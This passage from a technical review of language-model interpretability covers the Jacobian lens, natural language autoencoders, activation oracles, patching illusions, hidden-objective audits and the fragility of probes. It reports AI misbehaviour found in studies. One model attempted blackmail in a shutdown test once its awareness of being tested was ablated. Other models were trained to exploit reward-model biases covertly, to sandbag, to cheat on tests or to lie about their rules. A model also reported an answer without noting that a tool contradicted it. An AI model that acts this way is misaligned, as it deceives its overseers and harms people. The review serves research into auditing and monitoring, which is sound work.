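| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |

The remainder contained around 93% of the variation in the first experiment and 85% to 90% in the second, yet it had much less effect. Its success rate fell from 28% to 6% when the researchers kept the J-space part of the activation at its original values, because the remainder had mostly worked by changing the J-space in later layers.

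Other uses of the same information bypass the J-space. When Claude read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, it said the language was French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages. A model can therefore use a fact in two ways at once, and researchers who experiment on one may learn little about the other.

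### Removing the words

Gurnee and colleagues also tried removing the J-space altogether by ablating the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token position, across a range of layers. They spared the directions for any word the model was about to say. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Scores for classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage hardly changed. The model's translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of an unablated Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

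Performance on arithmetic word problems dropped much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, probably because the written steps replaced ones it would otherwise have had to hold in its activations.

The most worrying result comes from a safety test in which an AI assistant learns from emails that the executive planning to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but the J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model read the emails. After the researchers ablated the directions for about 30 such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%.

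So some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test, though in most runs it still refused on ethical grounds. The list also included general words such as "experiment" and "scenario", so the ablation may have removed more than the model's suspicion that it was being tested.

One model was trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Its J-lens readout included "reward" and "bias" even for unrelated questions. Neither word appeared in the J-lens readout of a comparison model without the hidden goal, or in the trained model's logit lens readout.

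Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that one theory of consciousness places in the brain. The swap and ablation results do not depend on that comparison.

### Where the Jacobian lens fails

The J-lens can only name concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection" (text planted to hijack a model) appears as two separate words, which a reader has to connect, and "photosynthesis" appears as the fragment "phot". Some swaps may have failed for this reason, if the model's representation of a concept does not match any single token's direction.

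The researchers tried to solve this problem with a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote passages that lead up to it, and the researchers compared the average activation at the end of those passages with the averages for other words. This lens could decode "photosynthesis", but like the tuned lens it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) instead derives a direction from the text of each candidate phrase, then checks that the ranking of phrases changes when a different activation replaces the original.

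A list of words also leaves out how the words relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a model counting a spider's legs or from one reading about eight spiders. The top words at some positions make no sense.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the average Jacobian is too crude over such a distance. In the last few layers, the readout becomes little more than the next token.

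The J-lens needs little compute, which is an advantage for monitoring. Once someone has computed the matrices, each readout takes one matrix multiplication per layer plus the output step. But a readout with no sign of trouble is weak evidence of safety. The Spanish passage shows that well-practised behaviour can bypass the J-space, and a habit of deceiving users might too. Gurnee and colleagues say they are not comfortable claiming that monitoring the J-space is sufficient.

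### Rebuilding an activation from a description

A method published two months before the J-lens describes activations in whole paragraphs instead of single words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained pairs of language models to translate activations into text and back (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is text.

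Both models start as copies of the model under study. The describer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token's vector, and it writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces a vector. As with a sparse autoencoder, training aims to minimize the squared reconstruction error, here after scaling each activation to length one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation.

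An untrained describer writes nonsense because it has not been trained on inputs where an activation replaces a word. Training therefore begins with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads text snippets that stop at random points and lists what a language model must be "thinking about" there. The describer learns to produce Claude's list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. Claude is given only the text, so its lists are guesses. After this stage, the pair typically explains 30% to 40% of the variance.

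Reinforcement learning then improves the descriptions by trial and error. In the version for open models, the describer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor turns each description into a vector. Suppose the activation is (0.6, 0.8). If one description leads to (1, 0), its squared error is 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.8. If another leads to (0.8, 0.6), its squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Training makes descriptions like the second more likely, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the same examples. A penalty limits how far the describer drifts from its starting style.

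The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the reward does not require a description to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as the activations rebuilt from it became more accurate.

### What NLAs found in audits

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. Across five such conversations, the descriptions repeatedly named the language the model was about to use and hardly ever named other foreign languages.

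The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples. This is strong corroboration because the faulty data exist independently of the NLA, and the NLA's output had indicated where to look.

In another case, the model used a calculator tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer and relied on that. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original problem, and they outweighed the tool's result.

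The researchers also edited descriptions to see the effect on the model. Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of the new lines were clumsy.

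Checking whether a model suspects it is being tested is harder, because nobody can observe the suspicion directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens in each response and flagged the response as aware if any description mentioned a test. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, all of them conversations about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing.

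Steering the model towards believing it was in a test raised the measure, and steering it the other way lowered it. Making test prompts more realistic also tended to lower the measure, and never raised it. The measure therefore seems to track something real, but not on an absolute scale. In the blackmail test, it indicated less awareness than the model had openly expressed, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

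The broadest trial used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden goal that the researchers knew. The model had learned from documents about an invented research paper that reward models, which score answers during training, have certain biases. Further training taught it to exploit these biases without saying so, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. An AI agent then had to find out why the model behaved this way.

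Agents with an NLA could find the cause without searching the training data. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text did not reliably help. But an NLA from a later layer did not mention reward models, and no NLA helped the agents find significantly more individual quirks. When agents could search just the part of the training data containing the documents about the invented paper, text search worked well and the NLA added nothing. NLAs are probably most useful to an auditor who does not yet know what to search for.

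NLAs also take a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so describing every token's activation is impractical in conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Asking a question instead

An activation oracle answers questions about an activation instead of writing a general description. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models on activations paired with questions with known answers. In one demonstration, a model had learned to give hints about the word "tree" without ever saying it. The oracle identified both the hinting game and the word from the model's activations. Training on more varied tasks made oracles better at answering questions unlike those in their training.

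Training an oracle is supervised learning, so it needs known answers, while an NLA needs only activations and the initial guesses. The question can also suggest the answer. An oracle asked whether a model represents the user as Russian may answer yes because that is a plausible reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it stronger evidence when an NLA mentions Russian unprompted. When they trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10%.

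*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a further problem, called text inversion. An activation contains a lot of information about the surrounding text, so an oracle can reconstruct that text and answer from it, as any reader would. Its answer may be correct without revealing anything about how the model interpreted the text. The same problem affects NLAs, which sometimes quote sentences from the input.

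### False descriptions that work

NLAs produce many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the Opus 4.6 NLA to ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the resulting claims against that text. Claims about the general theme were plausible 64% of the time, claims about particular people or things 28%, and claims about details such as quotations 24%. False claims were usually related to the text's topic. For a text about Korean historical records, the output named a source that the text did not mention.

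A reader can check these claims against the input. Auditors care more about what the model suspects or intends, and they cannot check claims about that in the same way.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests the wrong property, because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation without describing it correctly. If a describer writes "cats" for every text about dogs and "dogs" for every text about cats, the reconstructor can learn to reverse the labels and rebuild every activation perfectly, even though every description is false.

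Something close to this happened in an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B. The experimenters trained one NLA in the normal way and another from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. They then had a newer Claude model judge whether the claims in each NLA's descriptions were true of the text:

| Starting descriptions | Variance explained after warm start | Variance explained at the end | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
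|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's normal guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in reconstruction, but the second NLA's claims remained almost entirely false. The normal NLA's claims also became less accurate as its reconstruction improved, which is more troubling because nobody had tampered with that NLA.

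The experimenters suggest two explanations. The first is that the reconstructor relies mostly on a few true words. Even when told to lie, Claude almost always quoted the last token correctly, and knowing the last token reveals a lot about an activation. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's descriptions, which deals with that token, still explained 67% of the variance. The second is that the false claims form a code, as in the example of cats and dogs. Claude may invent different falsehoods for different kinds of text, and the reconstructor can learn the pattern.

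Training did remove falsehoods that carried no information. In another run, Claude ended every description with a demand for the destruction of Carthage. The sentence disappeared within 100 of 780 training steps, presumably because it was the same for every activation and took up limited space. A false claim that varies with the text can help the reconstructor, so training is less likely to remove it.

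### How far the objection goes

The experiment used one small, older model and a fifth of the text in Anthropic's own training run for that model. It also started an NLA from false descriptions, which nobody would choose to do in practice. The Opus 4.6 NLA was much more accurate than the normal Qwen one, though different judges scored them. In the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. But the Opus NLA explained less of the variance than the Qwen one (0.61 against 0.70), so developers cannot use reconstruction scores to decide which of two NLAs is more truthful.

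Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. Reconstruction worsened only slightly, so the information does not depend on exact wording. These tests would not expose the code in the example, however, because the French word for "dogs" would still stand for cats.

Their rhyming experiment is a better reply. Replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description made the model write about a mouse, which should not have happened if the words were arbitrary codewords. The words therefore had roughly their usual meaning, at least in that description. Researchers could run the same test on many more descriptions, including claims about what a model intends.

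Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions for their themes, trust a claim more if it recurs at several tokens, and then look for independent evidence. Recurring claims were more often true. On average, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

Later work tries to measure whether a description is true separately from how well the activation can be reconstructed from it. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) scores descriptions for usefulness, false claims and writing quality during NLA training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately and compares the describer's usual reconstructor with an independent one. The independent reconstructor should do badly if the describer and its usual reconstructor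 share a private code, though it could still do well if the description correctly quotes the last token.

Another option is to freeze the reconstructor before the describer starts reinforcement learning, so that the two cannot develop a shared code. Gurnee and colleagues did this in an extension of the J-lens, which describes an activation in a few short phrases. They expect this method to make fewer false claims than an NLA, but its phrases explained only 31% of the variation in the activations, measured after rescaling them to give every direction equal weight.

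## What tests separate a real representation from an artefact?

Several of the methods described so far have given promising results that turned out to mean little. A lie probe was detecting the words "I do not know" rather than lies, partly random sparse autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones, and a natural language autoencoder rebuilt activations from descriptions that were almost all false. Much the same tests expose such artefacts for every method, and the table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

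| Test | What passing it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The finding predicts labels on held-out data | The activations carry information related to the concept | Whether the information concerns the concept or something that accompanies it |
| It beats random controls | The result is specific to this direction or circuit | Whether a related concept would do as well |
| Intervening on it changes behaviour as expected | The output can depend on it | Whether the model relies on it when nobody intervenes |
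| It beats a simple baseline, such as prompting | Looking inside the model adds something | Whether the description of the mechanism is right |
| The method recovers a known answer | It works in at least one case where researchers can check | Whether naturally learned representations are as easy to find |
| It predicts behaviour nobody had observed | The finding holds beyond the data that suggested it | Whether a rival explanation makes the same prediction |

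Passing a later test does not make up for skipping an earlier one. For example, a method may recover a planted answer that anyone could have found by asking the model.

### Activation patching

The standard causal test is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give this example:

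1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one component, such as an attention head.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the saved one.
3. Compare the answer with the usual one, Rome.

If the model now answers Paris, the component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is. Often the patch moves the model only part of the way towards Paris, so researchers measure the gap between the two words' scores. If Rome normally leads Paris by 4 points and leads by 1 after the patch, the patch has removed 75% of the lead.

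The choice of prompts determines which components patching can detect. When both prompts mention famous landmarks, a component that only represents "this is a famous landmark" has about the same activation in both runs, so patching it has little effect, even if the model's output depends on it.

Researchers can also patch a single direction *v* of length one and leave the rest of the activation alone:

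*h*′ = *h*_B + (*h*_A·*v* − *h*_B·*v*) *v*

Here *h*_A is the saved activation and *h*_B is the activation in the second run. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a popular method, trains *v* so that this patch changes the output in the intended way.

### Switching on a dormant pathway

A patch along one direction can have exactly the intended effect even though the model does not normally use that direction. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that returns its input. For an input *x*, the hidden activation is (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second entry plus the third. The first entry does not affect the output. The second would, but it is always 0, so the network normally uses only the third to return its input.

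An input of 5 gives the activation (5, 0, 5), and an input of 3 gives (3, 0, 3). Patching from the first into the second along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (1, 1, 0) to the second activation, which gives (4, 1, 3). The output is then 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, but the third entry is still 3. The patch used the difference in the first entry to make the second nonzero, and no real input produces the resulting activation.

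This direction would also work as a probe, because the projection onto it is always *x*/√2. It can therefore pass both a prediction test and a causal test even though the network uses a different route. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in a network this simple, the distinction between the real and illusory directions depends partly on the choice of coordinates, since rotating the hidden layer can make the illusory direction look like the real one. In a large model, such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

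They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, on sentences that first mention Mary and John together and then break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The next word should be "Mary". The model partly relies on whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier work had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8, but DAS found a direction there that seemed to carry this information:

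| What the researchers patched | Share of the lead for the right name removed |
|---|---|
| All neurons in the MLP | −8% |
| The trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| That direction, minus the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% |
| The whole residual stream after the layer | 123.6% |
| A trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer, while patching one direction within it removed almost half of that answer's lead. The third row checks for the illusion by removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output. This should make little difference if the model really uses the direction, but most of the effect disappeared. The direction in the residual stream passed a similar check, and its effect was still 127.5%.

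The result also helps explain why other researchers could change a fact by editing a layer whether or not the fact seemed to be stored there. Makelov and colleagues show that such edits can work by switching on a dormant pathway, so a successful edit is weak evidence about where a model stores a fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Part of the disagreement is about goals. Researchers who want to explain a model's ordinary behaviour need to know whether it normally uses a direction, which may not matter if they only want to control the model.

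### Comparing the part with the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) check every learned direction by comparing its effect with that of patching the whole activation at the same place, which involves no training. They prove that if an activation is split into parts at right angles, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. So if patching one direction moves the score by 3 and patching the whole activation moves it by 1, patching the rest must move it by about −2. The direction's larger effect does not mean that it isolates the concept better.

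On movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction changed the model's answer three times as much as replacing the entire input did. The usual training objective rewards ever larger effects, so it selects such directions. Across 14 models, most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input. With the usual objective, DAS also found effects at places where patching the whole activation had no significant effect.

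The MLP direction in GPT-2 clearly fails by this standard, with an effect of 46.7% against −8% for the whole activation. The direction in the residual stream is more trustworthy, but its effect is still about 14% larger than the whole activation's, so some of it may come from training too.

Causal tests can also miss components that matter. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues (2023) in which later components took over when researchers removed an earlier one. The six neurons that promote a vowel after "an" are also redundant, so researchers have to test combinations as well as single components.

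### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even a perfect score on a causal test may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, or checking separately for each of the two cases where the output should be 1.

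The researchers found 85 circuits within this network that reproduced XOR perfectly with everything else removed. Each circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that might implement them. They found 159 ways to map the algorithms onto neurons that passed every patching test, including some for each algorithm.

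As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Selecting for the simplest interpretation still left more than one.

These networks are tiny, and the problem could be milder in language models, which learn many tasks. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

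Some researchers note that several explanations may be acceptable if each predicts the model's behaviour or helps to control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities and make the same predictions. However, two circuits that have given the same results on every test so far may predict different effects when someone changes the weights. A researcher who reports one circuit has shown that it is sufficient, but not that it is the only one.

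The meaning of a single neuron can also be ambiguous simply because researchers see only the texts they chose to look at. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues picked neurons in BERT's last layer and read the sentences that activated each one most strongly. A neuron's top sentences could suggest one clear theme in one dataset and a different theme in another. For example, if a neuron's top sentences were all about elections in a news collection but all about ovens in a cookbook, a researcher who had only the news collection would call it an election neuron.

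Directions in BERT have the same problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace it partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the narrow range of English sentences in any common dataset. They recommend testing a label on several datasets.

### Planting an answer and looking for it

Nobody knows the full truth about a real model, so researchers also build models with a known hidden goal and test whether an auditor can find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known audit of this kind in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their Claude model's hidden goal was to exploit the supposed biases of reward models without admitting it, the same kind of goal used to test natural language autoencoders. The researchers trained it to exploit 47 of 52 invented biases, but it also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general goal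 and not just a list of habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the secret, and three succeeded:

| Team | Access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | Sparse autoencoders | Both found the objective through features related to reward-model bias |
| One team | Training data and unrestricted sampling, but no sparse autoencoders | Found it by starting the model's reply with text that looked like private notes |
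| One team | Only the ordinary interface | Did not find it |

In a later comparison of eight techniques, analysing the training data and examining SAE features were the most effective. Searching the data for keywords worked only if the auditor already knew what to look for. The audit shows that SAEs can lead people to a hidden goal, but one team found it without them.

Audits like this are hard to repeat because the teams learn the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which looked for models that deliberately underperform, used ten models and one auditing team, which it acknowledges is too few to estimate detection rates. It also warns that identifying these models in hindsight is weak evidence that a technique would have worked blind.

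*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. Some versions learned from example conversations and others from documents describing the behaviour. All were then trained not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each tool. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

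With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used another model to write many varied prompts and did not look inside the target. The most successful of them, which had the target continue raw text, raised the rate to 58%. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and then given the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models with the stronger training. The logit lens and SAEs helped little on any type of model.

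Some of this may be due to the agent, and a better investigator might get more out of the same tool. In one model that cheated on programming tests, SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for how much can be learned by asking a model. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as approving a request only if logging is off. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave a false explanation, and some were not trained to explain it. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict others.

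Prompting did at least as well as any tool when the models' explanations of their own behavior were truthful. When those explanations were not truthful, gradient-based methods, which estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the decision, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Their outputs mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt rather than which of those facts decided the answer.

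How researchers plant a secret also affects how easy it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, the quirk was usually much easier to read from some models' activations than from others'. It was often harder to find when the researchers had mixed it into the model's normal post-training, and usually much harder when the model had learned it from another model's answers.

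How much internal tools help also depends on the type of secret. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that, in models with planted clinical biases, all three internal tools helped an auditor find racial bias, but steering made age bias harder to find.

Behaviours that arise by accident in normal training probably resemble the mixed-in quirks more than those researchers added afterwards. Success on a planted secret may therefore overstate how well a tool would do on a natural one, and failure is more informative. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) offers a way to test tools on natural behaviour by measuring how much a tool improves another model's predictions of what the target will do.

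### The MIB benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a shared benchmark for methods that locate circuits and concepts. Researchers submit their results for scoring on a private test set, which makes it harder to tune a method to the answers.

In the circuit track, the benchmark replaces everything outside a proposed circuit with activations from a different prompt. It then measures the gap between the circuit's preference for the right answer and the full model's, averaged over circuits of many sizes. A perfect score is 0. Random circuits scored about 0.7, and the best method on each task scored between 0 and 0.18.

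Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit. The best method ranked that circuit's connections above the others with an AUC of 0.81. Patching every connection one at a time, which measures each effect exactly, had tied or beaten every other method on the Mary and John task in GPT-2, but its AUC on the known circuit was 0.28, worse than guessing. This may be partly because the researchers ran this slow method on fewer examples, and because it can miss effects that depend on several connections at once. Even so, a circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour need not be the one the model uses.

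The concept track tests whether patching a proposed set of features changes one fact and leaves the others alone. DAS did best overall, and SAE features were no better than the raw entries of the activation. On a task about the continent a city is in, DAS averaged 75% on Gemma 2 2B, selected raw entries 66%, selected SAE features 64%, and the whole activation 48%. Patching the whole activation scores poorly because it changes other facts too, so DAS's higher score shows that it separates concepts to some extent. But DAS has an advantage over methods that aren't trained on the benchmark's score, because it trains its directions to raise that score.

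*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition built on MIB, which drew four teams and ten methods. Combining circuit-finding methods improved the results, though no method was best on every measure. In the concept track, two nonlinear extensions of DAS raised the average on the continent task from 75% to 83% or 84% on Llama 3.1 8B. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may learn the concept themselves instead of finding it in the model. As of November 2025, the leaderboard was still open, but its largest model had only 8 billion parameters.

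### Luck and selection

A finding may come from chance in the training run, the sample of prompts or the choice of what to report. One MIB team found that a connection could seem to help on some examples of a task and hurt on others. The team repeatedly resampled the data and kept only connections whose effect had a consistent sign, which made their circuits more faithful to the model. Szablewski and colleagues trained one family of models on the data in three different orders, which showed how much scores vary when nothing important has changed.

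Searching through many candidates makes chance matches likely. If a researcher checks 73,728 SAE features for a link with a concept, using a test that an unrelated feature has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, about 74 will pass even if none is related. One remedy is to choose the feature on one half of the data and test it on the other.

Striking examples can also arise by chance when there are many comparisons. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, which the agent identified in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs. If a tool made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would still appear up to about 1% of the time. The benchmark tests five tools that use activations on 56 models, so one or two such gaps among the 280 comparisons would not be surprising. This one is probably real, because the SAE features concerned AI regulation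 and other tools helped even more. But the model was one of the 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools, so the result was not an independent test.

Random controls need to go through the same selection as the finding. If a researcher tries a direction at 50 layers and reports the best result, that result should be compared with the best of 50 random directions, not the average. The control also has to match the claim. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads and MLP layers, with random sets of the same size. Removing the circuits did more damage than removing the random sets, but the circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP layers, so they revealed little about any particular task. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied from one example to the next. Anyone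 who claims to have found the circuit for addition should therefore also check that removing it harms addition more than unrelated tasks, and that most of the same parts appear when the numbers change.

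## Do probes still work after the model is updated?

An update can stop a probe from working by moving the concept to another direction. The effect depends on how far the concept moves.

### What a turned direction costs

Suppose a probe gives harmful requests an average score of 1 and harmless ones an average of −1, and the scores in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The averages are then 2 standard deviations apart. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives the AUC for a gap of *d*′ standard deviations:

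AUC = Φ(*d*′/√2)

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. For *d*′ = 2 the AUC is 0.92.

Suppose an update rotates the concept's direction by an angle θ and leaves the noise the same in every direction. The gap along the old direction then shrinks to *d*′ cos θ.

| Turn | Gap along the old direction | AUC of the frozen probe | AUC of a refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
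| 0° | 2.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 30° | 1.73 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

At 90 degrees the frozen probe is guessing, but a turn of 30 degrees does little damage.

An update can also shift every activation by the same amount. If the shift raises every score by 1 and the alarm threshold stays at 0, the share of harmless requests that set off the alarm rises from 16% to 50%. Checking only the AUC would miss this, because the ranking is the same and the AUC stays at 0.92.

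### Twelve updates to two small models

The main test of frozen probes is Duan's benchmark from June 2026. It uses two open chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and probes for four concepts:

- Harmfulness: whether a request is harmful.
- Privacy: whether a text contains personal information.
- Refusal: whether a request is really unsafe or only resembles an unsafe one, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.
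- High stakes: whether a situation is high-stakes, tested on synthetic prompts that cover the same topics in both classes.

Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization. Three were LoRA adapters, trained for general instructions, for safety, and for removing personal information from text. Three more were the same adapters merged into the model's weights. The last was a safety adapter trained with QLoRA, which trains a LoRA adapter on top of a quantized model.

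Duan trained five probes for each concept at each of six layers, froze them, and scored them on the updated models. Each combination of model, concept, update, layer and probe is one cell. Three of the quantized versions did not exist for Gemma, which left 2,520 of the 2,880 planned cells. Before the full run, Duan defined a big drop as an AUC loss of at least 0.05, and a failure as an AUC below 0.70.

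| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, standard 8-bit and 4-bit | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

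Quantization caused a big drop in about 2% of cells overall, which makes sense because it is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, while fine-tuning is meant to change it. Merging an adapter made almost no difference to which cells failed, so the damage comes from the change in weights, not from how a company serves the adapter. The gap between QLoRA and LoRA is harder to interpret because the QLoRA row contains one safety adapter, while the LoRA row averages three adapters with different purposes.

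The four concepts differed widely:

| Probe | Median AUC before the update | Big drops | Failures | Median change in share caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.85 | 57% | 28% | −7 points |
| Harmfulness | 0.95 | 36% | 4% | −10 points |
| High stakes | 0.98 | 21% | 4% | −12 points |
| Refusal | 0.99 | 8% | 0% | −3 points |

These percentages include the quantized models. Quantization accounts for only 16 of the 768 big drops, so at least 82% of the privacy cells must have had a big drop after fine-tuning.

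Duan suggests that privacy probes are fragile because they detect a narrow detail of the text, which fine-tuning may displace more easily than a broad concept like harmfulness. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also trained the models to handle personal information differently.

The starting scores probably matter too. Across the four concepts, the lower the probes' AUC before the update, the more big drops they had. In the simple geometry above, a turn of 45 degrees would take a probe from 0.85 to 0.77, which counts as a big drop, but would take one from 0.99 only to 0.96. Two probes can therefore turn by the same amount and have drops of different sizes.

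The high-stakes probes' AUC fell by only 0.014 in the median cell, but at a 1% false-positive rate, the share of high-stakes cases they detected fell by 12 percentage points.

These percentages are less certain than the large number of cells suggests, because all 1,680 fine-tuned cells come from eight adapters, four for each model. When Duan trained a safety adapter with three different seeds, the median change in AUC varied by up to 0.024. The benchmark covers no model above 7 billion parameters, no fine-tuning of all the weights, and only four concepts, one of them synthetic. It also mostly tests probes that read the prompt. In a small check of 12 cells, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082, against 0.030 for those that read the prompt, which suggests that monitors that look for deception in a model's answers may be less robust to updates.

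### Predicting which probes will fail

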